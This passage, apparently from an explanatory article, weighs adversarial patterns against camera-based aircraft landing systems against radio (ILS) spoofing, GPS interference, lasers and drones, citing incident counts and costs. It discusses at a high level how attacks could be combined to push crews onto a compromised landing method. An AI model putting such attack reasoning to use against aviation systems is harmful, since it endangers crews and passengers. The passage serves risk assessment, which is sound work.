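| Can single out one aircraft | Yes | Not without an added trigger |
| Best test so far | Real receivers, and a full approach in a simulator | Digital attacks, and trials against other kinds of network |

The radio attack is more practical in almost every row. A pattern's one clear advantage is that it needs no power and no attacker present when the aircraft arrives.

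Other kinds of interference happen every day. In August 2023, Munro thought GPS tampering was probably more feasible than changing an aircraft's height through ILS, but still difficult, partly because the antennas are on top of the fuselage. OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, estimated that false satellite signals affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January. Much of this was a side effect of military activity, and most of the aircraft were cruising, not landing. Still, it shows that false position signals can reach airliners on a large scale.

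Lasers are cheaper still, and using one requires no knowledge of neural networks or access to the airport. A laser can dazzle a pilot on approach. The FAA received 12,840 reports of people pointing lasers at aircraft in the United States in 2024, about 35 a day. Investigators do not appear to have attributed an airliner crash to a laser, which is further evidence that crews cope with a good deal of interference.

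Somebody who wanted to disrupt air travel would also get far more from a drone than from a pattern that made a few crews abandon their landings. Smith and colleagues estimated at 2019 fuel prices that an abandoned landing costs a Boeing 737's operator about $77 in extra fuel, plus $139 for a second approach. A diversion to another airport costs an airline between £10,000 and £80,000. The Gatwick closure cost easyJet alone £15 million.

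The engineers' argument is convincing about what attackers are likely to do today. The researchers can reply that it doesn't show a camera system to be safe. The system is still vulnerable even if there are easier ways to attack the aircraft, and those easier attacks may soon stop working.

The stronger part of their reply is that attacks can be combined. After the false glide slope, nine of Smith and colleagues' pilots switched to a satellite approach, eight used only the sideways part of ILS, six landed by eye, and three used older radio aids or guidance from a controller. Smith and colleagues point out that an attacker might want to push crews onto another landing method that was also under attack. If crews start turning to camera guidance when radio signals fail, easier radio attacks will make the aircraft more likely to depend on the camera, so a pattern will still be relevant.

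An attacker would still find it hard to prepare a pattern for that moment, since it would have to be at the right runway before the crew chose to land there. This would be less of an obstacle at a remote airfield with one runway and regular uncrewed flights than at a city with several airports.

The argument may also weaken over time. The Aerospace Industries Association's committee describes aviation as an industry with long product lives and slow change, while EASA warns that an AI system's protection may weaken faster than that of ordinary aircraft technology. A landing system approved around 2030 could still be flying in the 2050s, so its designers have to consider which attacks will be easiest then. By that time, better protection of radio signals may have removed some of today's alternatives to attacking the vision system.
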